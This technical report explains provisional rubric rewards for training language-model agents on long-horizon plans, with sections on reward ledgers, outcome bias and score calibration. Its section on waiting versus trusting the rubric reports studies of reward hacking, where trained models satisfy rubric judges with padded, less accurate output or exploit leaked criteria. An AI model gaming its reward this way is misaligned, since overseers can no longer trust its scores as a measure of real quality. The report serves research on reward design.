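# Provisional rubric rewards revised as outcomes arrive

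## What a provisional rubric reward is and why it is revised

A provisional rubric reward is a training score for a plan whose results are not yet known. Developers now train language models as agents that work through many steps with tools such as web search or a database, and some of these agents write plans whose results take months to arrive. A judge, usually another language model, can score such a plan from 0 to 1 on the day it appears by checking it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The trainer can use that score immediately. As real results arrive, often in pieces, the trainer revises the score towards what the plan has turned out to be worth, until the final outcome is known.

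Such a reward is needed because there is no quick way to check something like a six-month plan. In mathematics and coding, a program can verify an answer or run a piece of code within seconds, and training on such checks has worked very well.

### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring its actions and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a series of tokens can form a search query, a tool call or a paragraph of a plan. Each run of the agent produces a trajectory, which is the stored record of the plan and the steps that led to it. The reward is the number the trainer attaches to that trajectory. In the usual cycle, as described in the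 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy writes completions to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to make small changes to the policy's weights.

According to the same book, the popular algorithms learn from recently generated samples and do not store old ones. This suits rewards that arrive in seconds, but when a reward arrives after six months, many updates have changed the policy since it produced the plan being rewarded.

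A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so training uses the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the update pushes the log-probability of every token in a trajectory up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, with a force proportional to the advantage's size.

Two algorithms dominate this work, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the agent can still expect from its present position, and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out:

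advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of attempt *i* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

Here δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts at one planning task earn 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first plan more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely.

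PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy by clipping the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. GRPO-style methods keep similar ratios, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The choice of baseline matters once a reward can be revised. Under PPO, a new reward for one plan doesn't change the critic's existing predictions for other plans, but under GRPO it shifts the group mean and therefore the advantage of every other attempt in the group. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, and *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that such a baseline cannot assign credit within an episode. A sound diagnosis and a bad choice of supplier in the same plan therefore get the same advantage.

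### From written criteria to a score

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a company asks an agent for a plan to cut late deliveries from one of its warehouses. The plan succeeds if the share of late deliveries has fallen to an agreed target at month six. The company records the outcome as 1 if the target is reached and 0 otherwise. The plan also has milestones at months one and three, which provide partial outcomes, meaning results that arrive before the final one.

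The trainer can score the plan on the first day with the method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. A strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each task and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

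A short rubric for the warehouse might contain four essential criteria: the plan identifies which orders run late and why, schedules each change, stays within budget, and has a fallback in case the carrier cannot add collections. It might also contain an important criterion, that the plan sets measurable milestones, and an optional one, that it includes a comparison with a cheaper alternative. The agent's plan meets every criterion except the fallback, so its rubric score is (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5.0 = 0.80.

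The judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, with relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark over using a judge without a rubric. They found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract research goals from published papers, with a rubric of ten criteria for each goal, and trained another model to write research plans. The grader was a frozen copy of the planner from before training, and only the grader was given the criteria. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or wasting effort. The criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. Plans over 750 words lost reward,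 because a longer plan has more chances to touch a criterion and model judges tend to favour length.

### Waiting, trusting the rubric, or revising

The trainer of the warehouse agent could ignore the rubric and wait for the month-six outcome, which is what the company cares about. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting models in this way. The model states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a scoring rule that favours honest probabilities sets the reward. Forecasting suits the method because many questions settle quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses questions due to settle the next day.

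The final outcome of a warehouse plan isn't known for half a year. In scientific research the wait can also be expensive, and Goel and colleagues add that learning by real trial and error raises ethical problems when early plans are flawed. The outcome is also a noisy measure of a plan's quality, since a strike at the carrier can make a good plan fail. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) give both slowness and noise as reasons for training their agent, DeepForecaster, on a rubric that ignores outcomes.

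A good simulator shortens the wait for outcomes, but few real warehouses have one, and the outcomes are still noisy. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler in which an agent buys stock for 90 days. They trained an open model on whether its simulated quarter ended with more profit than a recorded reference run. On a business the model had not seen, the trained version lost an average of $4,495 a quarter and the untrained version lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, as the trained model withdrew protection for its customers once a quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training.

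Training on the rubric alone removes the wait, but the policy may learn to write plans that look good to the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes, judge errors and gaps in the rubric. To measure judge errors, they calculated the share of criteria a model had newly learned to satisfy, in the judge's view, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

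A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same class of evaluators without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. A plausible explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The size of the effect may not carry over to plans, because the run tested answers to questions and other models judged them.

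There are signs of the same problem when models are trained to write plans. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the training grader's scores kept climbing, but after about step 120 a stronger grader's scores no longer rose with them, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The researchers went back to the version from step 100. Human experts preferred its plans to the initial model's in 70% of comparisons, which is evidence that rubric training helps. But they found its plans less feasible, and the trained model won only 36.4% of the time on that question. The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better results, but nobody carried the plans out.

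A rubric's criteria can also leak into the task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PaperGym* that when the task and the criteria come from the same passage of a paper, a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the task. They took the task from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments, which cut leakage to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. This makes it harder to score well by paraphrasing, but a high score still does not show that the plan works.

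The wholesale simulator is the closest of these settings to the warehouse. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model there on an interim score, a daily restocking measure, the score rose but final 90-day profit fell, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash tie each morning's orders to the next. A rubric that checks each part of a plan separately could miss the same connections, though their measure was not itself a rubric. The models' written insights were also a poor guide to results. In 323 simulated quarters where missed deliveries drove customers away, frontier models wrote down the connection in 69. A judge who read the notes would have credited the diagnosis in all 69, but the models protected all their customers within three days of writing it down in only 12.

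Revising the reward is an attempt to keep the speed of the rubric and the authority of the outcome. The trainer uses the score on the first day but treats it as a first estimate. In the warehouse case the reward takes this path:

| Time | New information | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Rubric score from the judge | 0.80 (raw) |
| Day 0 | Past success rate of plans with similar scores | 0.55 (calibrated) |
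| Month 1 | Milestone met | 0.71 |
| Month 3 | Milestone missed | 0.50 |
| Month 6 | Target reached | 1 |

The raw score of 0.80 measures how much of the rubric the plan satisfies. A plan can satisfy four-fifths of a rubric without having an 80% chance of success, so calibration converts the score to an expected outcome of 0.55, meaning a 55% chance of success. This is the prior, the estimate that later evidence updates. The 0.50 at month three can be a sound estimate even though the plan eventually succeeds, because if the estimates are sound, about half of the plans in that position reach their target.

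Revising the reward as outcomes arrive lets the trainer learn from evidence at months one and three instead of waiting for the final outcome. If that evidence moves a plan's reward from above its baseline to below it, the advantage changes sign, and training should now discourage the plan it had encouraged. Revision also has considerable drawbacks. Updates based on the earlier reward have already changed the policy's weights. The same behaviour receives different rewards at different times, which can make training unstable. An agent rewarded for early milestones may also learn to pursue them at the expense of the final target.

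### Revising a reward and rewriting a rubric

A separate line of research changes the rubric itself. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that monitors the policy's current outputs and replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between them with checks on the differences that remain. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that, at the end of each stage, shifts weight towards the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous wording.

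Both methods change how the judge will score later work, and they respond to the quality of the model's outputs, not to news from the world. Suppose the company notices that its plans keep failing when a carrier runs out of capacity, and gives the fallback criterion more weight. Every future plan is then scored with the new weight. The old plan's reward moves from 0.55 to 0.71 because the result of its own first milestone came in. Here, "revision" means only this second kind of change. The two can work together, since a long run of downward revisions would be a good reason to rewrite the rubric.

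### How far practice has come

Most published systems train models with either rubric rewards or outcome rewards. Gunjal and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues use rubrics and never observe a real outcome. Turtel and colleagues use outcomes alone, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that is rewarded only once events in the news resolve. As of early December 2026, no published system appears to run the whole cycle of scoring a plan with a rubric, revising that reward as partial outcomes arrive, and using each revision in training.

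*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) presents an approach similar to revising provisional rewards. Its agent, Milkyway, returns to a forecasting question several times before the event resolves. New evidence changes the agent's working state and its next forecast, whereas revising a provisional reward would change the reward for a forecast the agent had already made.

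Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, describes a method that is closer still. Training starts on a fast, rough reward, and when a slower, more accurate one arrives, the method adds the difference between the two to a later update. In a toy decision problem with three states and two actions, this cut the error in the resulting policy by a factor of up to 47.9. Raj also checked the algebra on scores from real reward models but has not yet tested the method in a full training run of a language model. The delays Raj considers are also much shorter than a warehouse's. A slow code check or a queue for human review may hold a reward back by minutes or a few training steps.

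## Recording plans and deciding when an outcome counts

By the time the warehouse plan reaches its month-six deadline, the policy that wrote it will have been updated many times, and the developers may have replaced the judge and edited the rubric. Revising the plan's reward then depends on what the trainer saved. A reward ledger records, for each plan, the agent's work, the current reward and the evidence behind every change to that reward. The trainer has to fill in most of it on the day the agent writes the plan, because much of the information is hard or impossible to recover later.

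### What to store when the agent writes the plan

The ledger must store the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and search queries. With only the finished plan, the trainer could detect that the plan failed but could not train on the steps that led to it. The trajectory should include tool results, since the agent used them to choose its next step, and should mark which tokens came from the agent and which from a tool. Han and colleagues, for example, exclude search results from the training loss because the policy did not write them.

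To calculate the importance ratio, the trainer also needs the probability that the policy gave each token at the time. Some of the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) use this ratio to replay archived runs. A trainer who kept the old policy's weights could recover the probabilities by running the trajectory through them again, but only if the ledger identifies the right version. The version number also shows how many updates separate the plan from the model now in training. Under GRPO, the ledger must link the policy's attempts at the same task so that the trainer can recompute the group mean when one reward changes.

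A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without a record of which versions of the rubric and judge produced it. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge wrongly credited far more criteria than their strong one, so mixing the two judges' scores would make it impossible to work out how often plans scoring 0.80 succeed. The judge's verdict on each criterion is also worth keeping, because the total alone would not show that the warehouse plan lacks a fallback.

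The information cutoff is the date up to which the agent could obtain information. Unless the plan records it, nobody can tell whether a later assessment relies on facts that the agent could not have known. Recording cutoffs also lets one outcome test several forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent forecast the same event on several dates, each time with access only to articles available by then. Scoring every forecast against the eventual outcome turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The warehouse's month-six result can likewise test the estimates made on day 0 and at months one and three, if the ledger shows what was known at each point.

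A cutoff is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search engines' date filters let later information through, partly because publishers update pages without changing the date. Even correctly dated results can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Saving copies of the documents the agent read is therefore safer than saving links to them.

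The trainer should also write down the resolution rule on the first day, setting out what counts as success, which data decide it and when. Otherwise someone who already knows the result could choose the measure that makes the plan look best.

Departures from the plan can only be recorded once they happen. If the company hires a different carrier, for instance, the outcome is partly evidence about a choice the agent did not propose. Without a record of the change, training may reward or punish advice that nobody followed.

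### FutureWorld's daily cycle

The clearest working case of storing an agent's work and rewarding it later is Han and colleagues' forecasting environment, FutureWorld. Its training software, verl-tool-future, is a modified version of verl-tool, a framework for training agents that use tools. The cycle has five steps:

1. The system gathers upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. A language model removes questions that are unsafe, unimportant or impossible to settle objectively. About 2,047 remain on an average day, and the system selects 500 of them, balancing subjects and limiting near-duplicates.
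2. At 20:00, the agent starts on the questions. It makes four attempts at each, searches the web at least once per attempt and finishes with a probability. The system saves every search, result and forecast.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, using a separate program for each type of source. Each question's record includes its source, web address and expected resolution time.
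4. The system adds the outcome to each stored trajectory and calculates the reward, which is −(forecast − outcome)², with the outcome recorded as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. An invalid answer earns −1.
5. The system replays the completed trajectories and updates the model with GRPO.

On this timetable, the agent starts a new batch of questions half an hour before the system looks up the previous batch's outcomes. The model therefore goes through one daily round of training before it learns from the new batch. On the same schedule, the outcome of a six-month plan would arrive after about 180 rounds.

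Han and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, for eight consecutive days, saving a copy of each after every day. They tested all the copies and the untrained originals on the same 500 questions on the same day, so easier questions or fresher news cannot explain the differences. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while squared forecasting error and calibration error fell. In a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three trained models beat their untrained versions and, in some cases, GPT-5.4 with web search.

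This is good evidence that filling in rewards later can work when the delay is one day. But plans are also harder to score than forecasts for another reason. A forecast does not affect the event, so one outcome can score all four attempts. A company that receives four warehouse plans will probably carry out only one, so the other three will never have outcomes of their own.

### Outcomes that never arrive

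Over five days, an average of 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Some sources had not yet published a result, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. The system tries to retrieve each answer once and discards the question if that fails. At 500 questions a day, it would discard about 178 questions and over 700 saved trajectories. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers would have appeared within days, and name longer delays as an unsolved problem. For their daily benchmark, they wait two days instead of one, which increases the share of questions that resolve.

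Discarding cases wastes computation and can bias training. Missing cases that resemble the rest only reduce the amount of data, but if failures are more likely to go missing, success will look too common in the cases that remain. Suppose 50 of 100 warehouse plans succeed, and companies abandon 20 of the 50 failing plans without taking a final measurement. A trainer who discards those 20 will see 50 successes in 80 plans, a success rate of 62.5% instead of 50%. The policy will also get no penalty for writing the kind of plan that companies abandon.

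Drug trials show the same pattern. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* (Suñé, Suñé and Montoro, 2013) followed 785 finished trials that a Barcelona hospital's ethics committee had approved. The median time to publication was 2.09 years for trials that favoured the new drug and 3.21 years for those that did not. Among trials whose results could be established as positive or negative, 53% were positive, compared with 58% of the published ones. Only 21.3% of trials that stopped early were published.

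The time an outcome takes to arrive can also vary with the type of case. In advertising, where the outcome is often a purchase some time after a click, *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) reports that the fastest group made up 21.4% of all purchases but 25.8% of those observed in time for training. The slower purchases also tended to be harder to predict. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) suggests that removing delayed cases widens the gap between the training data and the cases a model later handles. Similarly, a warehouse trainer who kept only quick results might produce a policy that is good at quick fixes but poor at slow, structural changes.

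The size of the bias varies between fields, so a trainer should measure it instead of assuming it. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research*, a study of Swedish articles, found that significant results took an average of 60.8 months from study start to publication and non-significant results took 69.6 months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

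Measuring the effect of late outcomes requires a record that keeps its earlier entries. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used the health records of more than 5 million US patients, in which each update adds a new dated row. The dates showed which patients' race and ethnicity data arrived late. The delays differed between groups, and at individual practices they often distorted estimates of how common a health outcome was by 10 percentage points or more. Common methods for guessing the missing data did not reliably fix the errors. A trainer who keeps dated entries can compare late results with prompt ones in the same way, though this does not help with results that never arrive.

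A resolution rule can itself introduce bias if success can resolve earlier than failure. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so before 2036 a dataset of resolved questions can include it only with that answer. Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the evaluation date. If plans like the warehouse one counted as successes as soon as they hit their targets, every plan resolved by month four would be a success. The final outcome of every plan should therefore be decided at month six, with earlier results used only as evidence for a provisional reward.

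### Rules for late, cancelled, disputed and corrected outcomes

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have long had to decide what counts as an outcome, and several of their rules suit a reward ledger.

When an outcome is late, the trainer can keep checking for it for a fixed period and leave the reward at its latest estimate in the meantime. The ledger should record both when the event happened and when its result was entered. Turtel and colleagues date a resolution by the earliest source that supports it, so that a slow lookup doesn't make an event appear more recent than it was.

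A plan that a company cancels because it was failing or cost too much should count as a failure. But if the company closes the warehouse for unrelated reasons, the plan has no outcome, and the trainer can close the entry at the last estimate and mark it void. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, used a similar rule in a disputed market. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, the exchange's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that the published rules had always provided for settlement at the last traded price if a death occurred. Some traders still objected, even though Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses.

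Disputes are easier to settle if the rule names one person or body to decide them, preferably with no stake in the plan. Under the *question writing* guidelines of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, administrators make this decision and question writers cannot. Turtel and colleagues use a separate language model that has no access to the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise, but it cannot adjust its verdicts to suit the model being trained. The researchers discard cases it cannot resolve with high confidence, which could bring back the bias from missing outcomes.

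A clear rule can still measure the wrong thing. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a given date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as no because the rule required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A ranked list of sources reduces this risk. In a contract on a golf tournament, Kalshi lists the sport's governing body first and then several news organisations. Kalshi can also replace a source that becomes unreliable, and it announces the change publicly.

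The golf contract ignores any revision made after the contract expires, since an exchange has to pay people and close the account. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes how disputes can arise on another prediction market when a rule does not specify whether preliminary or final data count. A trainer has no payout to reverse, so it can accept corrections for a set period, as long as each one is added as a new row. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases now lack the original figures, so they no longer show what investors knew at the time.

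### A ledger entry for the warehouse plan

The first part of the entry dates from the day the agent wrote the plan and never changes. The details below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Second of four attempts at the task, and the one the company chose |
| Date and policy | 12 January 2026, policy version 310 |
| Trajectory | All tokens with their probabilities, and copies of all tool results |
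| Information cutoff | 11 January 2026 |
| Rubric score | 0.80 under rubric version 3 and judge version 2; fallback missing |
| Success | At most 8% of orders late in the 30 days before 12 July |
| Sources, in order | Warehouse order system; carrier's monthly report |
| Who decides | An analyst outside the planning team who has not seen the score |
| If late | Check weekly for 60 days, then close as void at the last estimate |
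| If cancelled | 0 if abandoned over results or cost; otherwise void at the last estimate |
| If corrected | Accept changes for 60 days after the first final result |

The second part grows as news arrives:

| Event date | Entry date | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 12 January | Rubric score converted to an expected outcome | 0.55 |
| 12 February | 13 February | First milestone met | 0.71 |
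| 3 March | 5 March | Departure: extra collections start three weeks late | 0.71 |
| 12 April | 24 April | Second milestone missed | 0.50 |
| 12 July | 14 July | 7.6% of orders late; target reached | 1 |
| 12 July | 2 August | Figure corrected to 7.9%; target still reached | 1 |

The March entry does not change the reward, but it suggests that the company may have missed the April milestone because it was slow to carry out the plan. The two April dates show that the plan kept its reward of 0.71 for 12 days after the missed milestone, so any training update that used the plan in that period relied on an outdated estimate. If the August correction had put the figure at 8.2%, the new row would have changed the reward from 1 to 0, and the July row would still show why training had treated the plan as a success.

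## Turning a rubric score into a prior for the outcome

The warehouse plan scored 0.80 because it met four-fifths of the rubric by weight. That score doesn't measure late deliveries, so it has to be converted before it can stand in for an outcome. Adding a few easy criteria to the rubric would raise every plan's score without making any more plans succeed. Scores also depend on the grader. In Goel and colleagues' work on research plans, a strict model grader passed reference solutions drawn from published papers on only 24.1% of the criteria, while more lenient human experts passed the trained model's plans on 79.8%.

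### Fitting the conversion

The trainer can estimate the conversion from past plans whose outcomes are already in the ledger. Suppose these plans averaged 0.50 on the rubric and 40% of them succeeded. The trainer plots each plan's outcome (1 or 0) against its score and fits a straight line, which has a slope of 0.5. The prior for a new plan is then:

prior = average outcome + slope × (score − average score)

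For the warehouse plan, this gives 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.55.

With a slope of 0.5, a plan that scores 0.10 higher than another is, on average, 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. On this line, a perfect score gives a prior of 0.65 and a score of zero gives 0.15. If the slope were zero, the score would carry no information and every plan would get a prior of 0.40. Some fitted lines go below 0 or above 1 at extreme scores. A logistic curve avoids this because it flattens out near both limits.

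The past plans should have the same rubric version, judge version and resolution rule as the new plan. If companies abandoned plans because the plans were failing, those plans must stay in the data as failures, or the 40% success rate will be too high.

Under GRPO, converting rubric scores to priors doesn't change the advantages on day 0, because the conversion is linear and GRPO's normalisation cancels it out. For example, four attempts that score 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50 get priors of 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40, which produce the same advantages as the original scores.

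Converting rubric scores to priors matters once real results start to arrive, because the revised estimate is a chance of success, while a raw score is a share of criteria met. Comparing the two can reverse the direction of an update. At month three, the estimate for the chosen plan is 0.50. If the other three attempts still have their raw scores, the group mean is 0.525, so training discourages the plan. If they have their priors, the mean is about 0.44, and training encourages it.

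### How uncertain the prior is

Even if 0.55 is exactly right, the plan will end up at 0 or 1, and more past data won't change that. What more data can reduce is the uncertainty about the 0.55 itself. For a straight line, the usual estimate is:

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n* + (score − average score)² / (*n* × *v*))

Here *n* is the number of past plans, *v* is the variance of their scores and *s* is the typical distance between an outcome and the line. In the warehouse example, we assume the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, which makes *s* about 0.48.

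| Past plans with known outcomes | Standard error of the slope | Standard error of the prior at a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With 100 plans, a 95% range for the prior is roughly 0.34 to 0.76, and the data are consistent with a slope of zero. Both results depend on the plans being independent. Ten plans from one company that had a bad year contain less information than ten plans from ten companies. The trainer can allow for this by refitting the line many times on random samples of companies, instead of plans, and measuring how much the prior varies.

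The formula also shows that the error grows with distance from the average score. This is a problem if the company always carries out the top-scoring attempt, because the ledger holds outcomes only for high scores and the line must be extrapolated to lower ones. Occasionally carrying out a lower-scoring attempt would give better data, though a company may reasonably refuse.

With only a few resolved plans, the fitted slope is mostly noise, so the trainer should pull it towards a value that other evidence supports. Suppose slopes for other kinds of business plan average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20 warehouse plans give a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.72. If the trainer weights each figure by its precision, the warehouse data get only about 15% of the weight. The combined slope is 0.24, and the prior for a score of 0.80 falls from 0.55 to 0.47. With no resolved plans,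 the trainer has to start from the success rate of similar projects and a small assumed slope. First milestones can help sooner than final outcomes, since the trainer can see after a month whether higher-scoring plans are at least starting better.

### Do early scores predict results?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which researchers carried out research ideas that other experts had already scored on paper. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Each of the 43 researchers received a random idea from a topic they knew and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished papers and code from 1 to 10.

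| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first and lower at the end. Their larger drop is statistically significant on all four measures, but their lower final scores are not significant when each idea counts as one data point. A line fitted on human plans could therefore badly overrate a model's plans. The past plans used to fit the line should come from the model itself, or the line should at least have a separate average for each source.

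The scores before execution were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. Overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to end up less exciting, with a correlation of −0.32. In groups this small, none of these figures is clearly different from zero, so a modest positive relation remains possible. The invented warehouse data has a slope of 0.5 but a correlation of only about 0.15.

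The reviewers' comments suggest that the scores changed because execution revealed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Before execution, many reviewers had assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. A rubric judge on day 0 is in the same position as those reviewers. The researchers who carried out the ideas also replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects, but leaving those six out did not change the findings. The study is limited as evidence about rubrics because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, people gave the early scores without a task-specific rubric, and the final measure was another review.

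A smaller study, Li and Chen's *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), found a similar result. It paired untested rewrites with 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out. A judge that read only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not solve the problem.

Scores for the agent's process have a similar weakness. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in most failed research runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones.

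Goel and colleagues' results look more encouraging, but they measure experts' preferences between plans, not the results of carrying them out. For each of 100 research goals, three experts from a pool of 25 in machine learning compared plans from the trained and untrained models, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The trained model's plans received an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's, and in 73.4% of comparisons the experts predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results. Si and colleagues' reviewers made the same kind of judgement before the experiments, when the AI ideas looked better than they turned out to be.

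Even the link between model scores and expert preference was weak. Goel and colleagues compared the majority vote of three frontier models with the experts' consensus and found agreement of 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of the weakness comes from judges misreading the plan. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, checked 18 models against human labels on 2,458 yes-or-no judgements about whether an output met a criterion. The best accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on long records of coding work, achieved by two different models. A majority vote over several judgements helped, with diminishing returns. Random mistakes flatten the fitted slope because some plans score high by luck. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the rubric can still contain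 the wrong criteria.

### Keeping only criteria that improve the ranking

A trainer with enough outcomes can use them to choose the criteria as well as to fit the line. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, whose work ends with software tests that pass or fail. Its method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), scores an unfinished attempt by how likely it looks to pass.

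To build a rubric for training, CER collected several past attempts at the same task, cut each one off after a fixed number of turns, and kept its final test result. A strong model compared the successful and failed attempts and proposed criteria, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code. A judge then scored the shortened attempts with the new criteria. CER kept the criteria only if they increased the number of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success scored higher.

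The strong model was better at naming useful criteria than at weighting them, and often gave too much weight to secondary behaviour. Keeping the same criteria but fitting new weights to past results raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs. The warehouse rubric's weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 are also guesses, and may have the same fault.

Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B on attempts that stopped after 40 turns, with the rubric score as the only reward. The trained model solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for a version trained on complete attempts and real test results, and 44.5% for the untrained model. The 1.9-point lead is tentative because the reported margins of error do not cover differences between training runs. CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. In a separate experiment, they used CER to choose which unfinished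 attempts to continue. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, this solved 67.6% of 500 tasks, compared with 63.4% for the best competing method. With Qwen 3.6 27B, it solved 71.4%, compared with 69.4%.

During training, the rubric ordered only 60.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidently, a fairly weak predictor can still be useful for training. One reason is that CER compares attempts at the same task and subtracts the group mean, so overrating every attempt by the same amount has no effect. That subtraction also means CER cannot supply a prior of 0.55, which requires the right level as well as the right order.

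Yao and colleagues' method would be hard to copy for warehouse plans because they could test every attempt at a task, while a company usually carries out only one plan. The trainer would have to compare plans for different warehouses, and differences in difficulty would make the ranking less reliable. With a hundred outcomes, fitting one slope for the overall rubric score is safer than fitting a weight for every criterion.

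### Why the top-scoring plan is overrated

Suppose a company chooses the highest-scoring of ten plans that are equally good. The winner is the plan with the luckiest scoring error, so its score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the best-looking option leads to disappointment on average even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. It is a mistake to believe the winner's estimate, though the choice itself may be sensible, as the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out.

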